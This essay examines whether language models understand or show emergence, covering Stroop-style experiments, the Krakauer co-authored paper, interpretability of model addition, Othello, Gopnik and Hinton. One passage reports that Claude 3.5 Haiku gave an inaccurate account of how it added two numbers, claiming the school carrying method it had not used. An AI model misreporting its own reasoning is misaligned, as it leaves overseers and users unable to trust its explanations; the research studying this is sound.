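Psychologists distinguish quick, practiced responses from slow, effortful reasoning, and Sripada finds a similar division in language models. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball" relies on an association stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. But a model can also pick up a new pattern from the prompt without changing its weights. After reading that Einstein is German and Gandhi is Indian, it completes "Marie Curie is" with a nationality, though she is better known as a scientist. Models can also write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer.

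Sripada's lab tested the division with a version of the Stroop task. As Sutton describes the original task in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink color, though reading the word comes more easily. Sripada's team gave a small model the text "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", preceded by a rule that swapped red and blue. They found separate pathways inside the model for the habitual answer and the answer the rule required. A very long rule weakened performance only when habit and rule disagreed, as one would expect in a person. The model had not been trained as an assistant, so Sripada concluded that learning to predict the next word was enough to produce both kinds of processing. He had once assumed that evolution built them into the brain.

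Lewis offers evidence from reading, where a language model's attention to earlier words predicts how long human readers look at each word, though nobody trained the model to do this. Sripada compares the design of these networks to an older theory of the mind, in which many if-then rules read and update a shared working memory. He concedes that engineers built the shared memory into the networks, so the models did not learn it.

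Other results are mixed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) supports convergence, finding that models, like human minds, divide into specialized parts. But *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models and people the same tasks, found that a conflicting word in a Stroop test cut the models' accuracy from 93% to 56%, and people's only from 98% to 93%. The gap was much smaller in the larger models. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured how seeing a word once affects later responses to it, and found that people's behavior fell between that of raw text predictors and trained assistants. It also traced the fast and slow modes to assistant training, which is hard to reconcile with Sripada's view that prediction alone produces them. Sripada said that he was favoring one side for the audience's benefit, and that models need at least a thousand times as much text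 as a child does.

The resemblance is real but rough. It challenges the first premise, because slow, rule-governed reasoning can be described without mentioning feeling. It doesn't affect the second, since Sripada doesn't claim to know whether the models feel anything. Krakauer could accept all of these findings and reply that the models have slow processing but do not deliberate. He would still have to explain why functionalism should stop at slow processing when both kinds of processing can arise in the same network.

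### What the concession leaves

Krakauer conceded that machines might solve many problems without comprehension. He also wondered whether people were "kind of a dead end", with comprehension a great trick that turns out not to be needed. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which fits his concession. Given that concession, nobody can use the argument about feeling to predict that a machine will fail at some task.

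The claim about feeling could still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat machines, and for whether a machine that writes a kind letter to a grieving man shares any of his grief. But Krakauer also kept one reservation about what machines can do. He said that he and Mitchell, as they talked, were capable of open-ended thought that went beyond the topic, and he struggled to see how a machine would match it. If machines can't, the failure should show in what they produce, whether or not they feel anything.

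## What tests and the insides of language models show

The 2025 joint paper tried to settle an argument that began with a set of test scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues plotted the accuracy of language models against their size. On some tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one from 2020 with 175 billion got 80%. Wei's group called abilities that appeared in this way "emergent".

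Krakauer and colleagues thought that most people who applied the word "emergence" to language models were misusing it. Much of their paper's vocabulary comes from complexity science, David Krakauer's field, but its claims belong to all three authors.

### Why a jump in scores is not emergence

Part of the jump may come from the marking, since a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*³. The scores would then correspond to a *p* of about 22% for the smallest model, 43% for the next and 93% for the largest. These values rise much more steadily than the scores, especially given that the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the middle one, with no model in the series between them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues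 made this kind of argument in 2023, though other researchers doubt that it explains every jump.

Krakauer and his co-authors would not have accepted even a real jump as proof of emergence. In physics, emergence means that a system has a new and shorter description that still predicts what it does. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without following a single molecule. This kind of simplification, called coarse-graining, doesn't require a sudden change. To show emergence in a language model, someone would have to find a few internal variables that explain how it does a task without tracking its billions of individual weights.

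The three authors also distinguish two sorts of system. In what they call "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do that. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in a great deal of structured information from their surroundings and adjust their parts to fit it. If training builds addition into a model piece by piece, the sudden appearance of correct sums may be no more remarkable than a program starting to work when the programmer adds the last line.

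Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. In a flock of birds, for example, each bird follows a few rules about its neighbors, and the whole flock avoids obstacles. But the authors insist that good performance can't establish emergence, and that doing so requires looking inside the system.

### Calculators and mathematicians

Even a genuine emergent capability would fall short of what Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods, but it can't recognize that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose, as people can. Physicists, for example, found that the inverse-square law, which describes how gravity weakens with distance, also applies to electric forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues sum this up as "less is more". In their view, a gifted mathematician has a modest set of ideas that explain more and more, rather than a huge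 collection of calculators, and is usually rather poor at calculating.

They also build speed and low energy use into the definition, which seems like a mistake. If a machine used a power station's output to discover the inverse-square law, the law would still be a compact idea that applies to many things. It matters more whether language models form such ideas and reuse them.

### How a model adds

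A model could get a perfect score on sums of two three-digit numbers either by storing a table of every answer or by using the method children learn at school. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so the table would need 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. The school method needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length, including the four-digit numbers that the table doesn't cover.

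Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer at somewhere near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Claude answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. It used neither a stored table of sums nor the method taught in school, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers think Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

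This looks like competence without comprehension, though many cyclists would also wrongly explain how they stay upright. The last-digit step is harder to dismiss, because Claude also uses it on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The researchers found Claude using it in a table of astronomical observations, to help predict the minute at which a measurement would end, and in a list of academic references, where a journal's age and volume number imply the year of publication. When they replaced it with the step for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Claude was therefore using one small piece of knowledge for several purposes.

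Krakauer and his co-authors cited the same research for a different reason. Anthropic's team had said that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully seemed to require an overwhelmingly large diagram, which is the opposite of a compact theory. The team also warned that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

Researchers have found tidier mechanisms in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating it, much as a person can find the time four hours after ten o'clock by moving the hour hand around the dial. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same decimal mechanism to add months, weekdays and 24-hour times. For addition, at least, this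 model is therefore not just a collection of separate calculators.

These discoveries may be incomplete. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that most such studies leave out carrying, and that nobody has found a component that can change a digit and correctly update the resulting carry.

Carrying also causes many of the models' mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the leading models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, added long numbers poorly. Most errors came from misaligning digits or misjudging a close carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that is 82% for ten close carries and 36% for fifty. A person adding long numbers mentally would get worse in the same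 way, though a program following the school method would not. Since Krakauer and his co-authors allow mathematicians to be poor calculators, they can't hold such errors against a model.

The network itself can do better. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition rule directly into the weights of two small models. They made no errors on the final test, which went up to 30 digits, while a model trained on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew. This shows that training may leave a network with a worse method than it could use, but not that training can't find the rule, since better training methods exist.

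### A board game and a set of rooms

Krakauer and colleagues saw a possible case of emergence in a model that plays the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of legal moves, yet they could read the state of every square from its internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the model uses this board, which seems harsh.

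Its other caveat is better. A later analysis concluded that the model works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few situations, rather than one general rule for flipping discs. Even so, the board is a real coarse-graining, a good summary of the moves so far. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and a player needs only the position and whose turn it is to know which moves are legal.

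As an example of failure, Krakauer told Brain Inspired in January 2024 that language models had done terribly in navigation tests by the cognitive scientist Ida Momennejad. In those tests, from 2023, she and her colleagues described connected rooms in words and asked eight models for routes. The models invented connections between rooms and got stuck in loops. By 2025 a team that included Momennejad had got GPT-4 to plan much better, without retraining it, by dividing the work into separate jobs such as proposing moves and checking them. The earlier failures therefore partly reflected how people had used the model.

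This is one of the errors that the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf warn against in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026). Testers may overlook something incidental that keeps a capable model from succeeding, or dismiss a model's method just because it differs from people's. Claude adds in an odd way, for example, but that is not a reason to say it can't really add.

### Borrowed thought

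Krakauer's explanation for the models' successes, in the same 2024 interview, was that the most impressive AI "parasitizes" recorded human thought.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, made a related argument on the Santa Fe Institute podcast that September. She thinks asking whether a language model is smart makes no more sense than asking whether the university library is smarter than she is, even though the library contains more information. She regards the models as a cultural technology, like writing or print, that lets people learn from other people. She doesn't mean this as an insult, since writing changed how people think.

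Gopnik also compares AI to the folktale of stone soup. Hungry visitors claim they can make soup from stones, then persuade villagers to improve it with a carrot, an onion and a chicken. In her version, the stones are the algorithms, and the public provides the text, the ratings of answers and the carefully worded prompts.

She is right about where a model's material comes from, but a mathematics student also gets nearly everything from books and teachers, and may still understand it. Comparing a model to a library works well when the model repeats or combines what people have written, but badly when it answers a question that nobody had answered, because a library can't do that.

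Gopnik's argument about exploration is stronger. She described her one-year-old grandson hitting a xylophone with each end of a mallet to see which made a noise, whereas language models, she said, just let the data "waft over them". *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-authored, had adults and models find out which objects set off a detector by choosing which ones to try. Sometimes a single object was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. Some leading models came close to people at working out the answer, but they often explored less efficiently. This supports part of Gopnik's view, though the models did choose their own experiments, which a library can't do.

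### Learning from an instruction

Krakauer and colleagues made one claim in the joint paper that is unusually easy to test. They described how a short explanation can reorganize activity in a person's hippocampus, and wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated anything similar in a language model.

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt, is the obvious place to look. The model's weights stay fixed, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the human study measured the firing of neurons, not changes in the connections between them.

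*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes behavioral experiments in which models received rules for invented languages, and following the rules meant going against familiar patterns of words. Across three families of rules, the models shifted toward the responses that the rules' meaning predicted, though they complied less often with harder rules. Sripada's team, whose prompt swapped red and blue, also found a separate internal pathway for the answer that the new rule required.

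Together these results come close to what the joint paper said was missing. A stricter test would give a model the task the hospital patients did, with four pictures and two hidden contexts, and check whether an explanation makes the arrows between the model's internal states more parallel.

Krakauer and Stanley argued that H.M. used what he knew about the mirror even though he soon forgot it. Krakauer could object that the model loses the lesson when the conversation ends, but by the same reasoning, this doesn't show that it failed to understand the instruction. The forgetting may still be a serious handicap, as Krakauer thinks H.M.'s amnesia would have been in tennis.

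The results on analogy, which the joint paper treats as central to intelligence, are similarly mixed. In *Capacities and Limitations of AI Systems*, Millière summarizes a study in which he and his colleagues asked people and models to match the relations between words with relations between strings of letters and symbols. Advanced models did as well as people in several conditions, but distracting meanings affected models and people differently. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied how people infer rules and found that language models fitted people's behavior at least as well as the best symbolic theory. The models and that theory differed on what sort of rules people use, so the models were probably not implementing the theory internally.

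### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the joint paper's example of someone who considers the models intelligent. He thinks digital computers are probably much better than brains at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

One of Hinton's reasons is that computers can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can train on different material and pool the changes to their weights, so each copy benefits from all of it. People have to compress what they know into sentences, which Hinton considers a severe limitation. Krakauer and colleagues think this limitation is the reason for human success. People can't teach mathematics by copying synapses, so they draw a few figures on a page, and over generations they have found ideas compact enough to pass on this way.

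Hinton also believes that the models have to find compact ideas. A large model has far fewer connections than a brain but knows many more facts, and he argues that it can fit them in only by noticing what different subjects have in common. When asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, a question Hinton likes to use, GPT-4 could answer that both are chain reactions. The heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and the bomb produces neutrons faster as it makes more of them. Someone may have written this down before, so the answer proves little. But Hinton's argument is a reason to expect a system trained to predict text to find ideas that are compact in something like the way the inverse-square law is. The shared addition mechanism in Llama is a small example.

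### What a model's proof shows

The joint paper used a mathematician to illustrate what language models lack. There are two ways to interpret a model's proof of something previously unproved.

A defender of the joint paper can say that the model reached its result by sheer computation. Krakauer and colleagues allowed that many problems might need brute force, and they expected language models to be extraordinarily useful for those problems. On this view, understanding comes only when people see how to reach the same result with less computation.

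But mathematicians often simplify each other's proofs, and nobody takes this to mean that the original proof was found by mere calculation. There are also far too many possible proofs to search blindly, so something in the model must have picked out promising ideas. This reading is more convincing than the comparison to a calculator, because a pocket calculator can't find a proof and nobody had written this one down for the model to copy.

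Even so, a proof can't establish emergent intelligence by the paper's standard, which requires evidence from inside the network. We can't tell from a finished proof whether the model relied on a few flexible ideas or an enormous number of narrow ones.

### Failures, and a paper about them

The models still fail at things that people find easy. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reviewed such cases in February 2026. According to Live Science, the review argued that the current design makes models prone to losing track of information they need, which may limit how intelligent they can become. People also lose track of things, so this kind of failure doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

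*CogBattery* tested 54 open models and found some mistakes that were especially unlike human ones. In one test, people or models go through a series of items and report when one matches the item a set number of steps back. Like people, the models fell for lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, but they also raised far more false alarms than people did over items that were not lures. When models could bet on their answers, most made the same bet every time, including some models that were usually right. Gopnik and Krakauer both consider it important to know how far to trust one's own conclusions, and these models were bad at it. *CogBattery* did not test the strongest commercial models.

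Krakauer is studying the failures himself. In April 2026 he said on The Jim Rutt Show that he was writing a paper on them with Millière and others, which does not seem to be out yet. He said Claude's reading of the data had astonished him, but he didn't mention whether any of its suggestions had held up, so his account shows only that Claude can propose sensible hypotheses.

He nevertheless took it seriously as a sign of where science was going. He thought that in some fields AI would probably be a better sparring partner for a scientist than other people in less than a year, and he admitted to feeling some vertigo. He said he might find something else to do if a model could interpret his data and suggest experiments better than he could.
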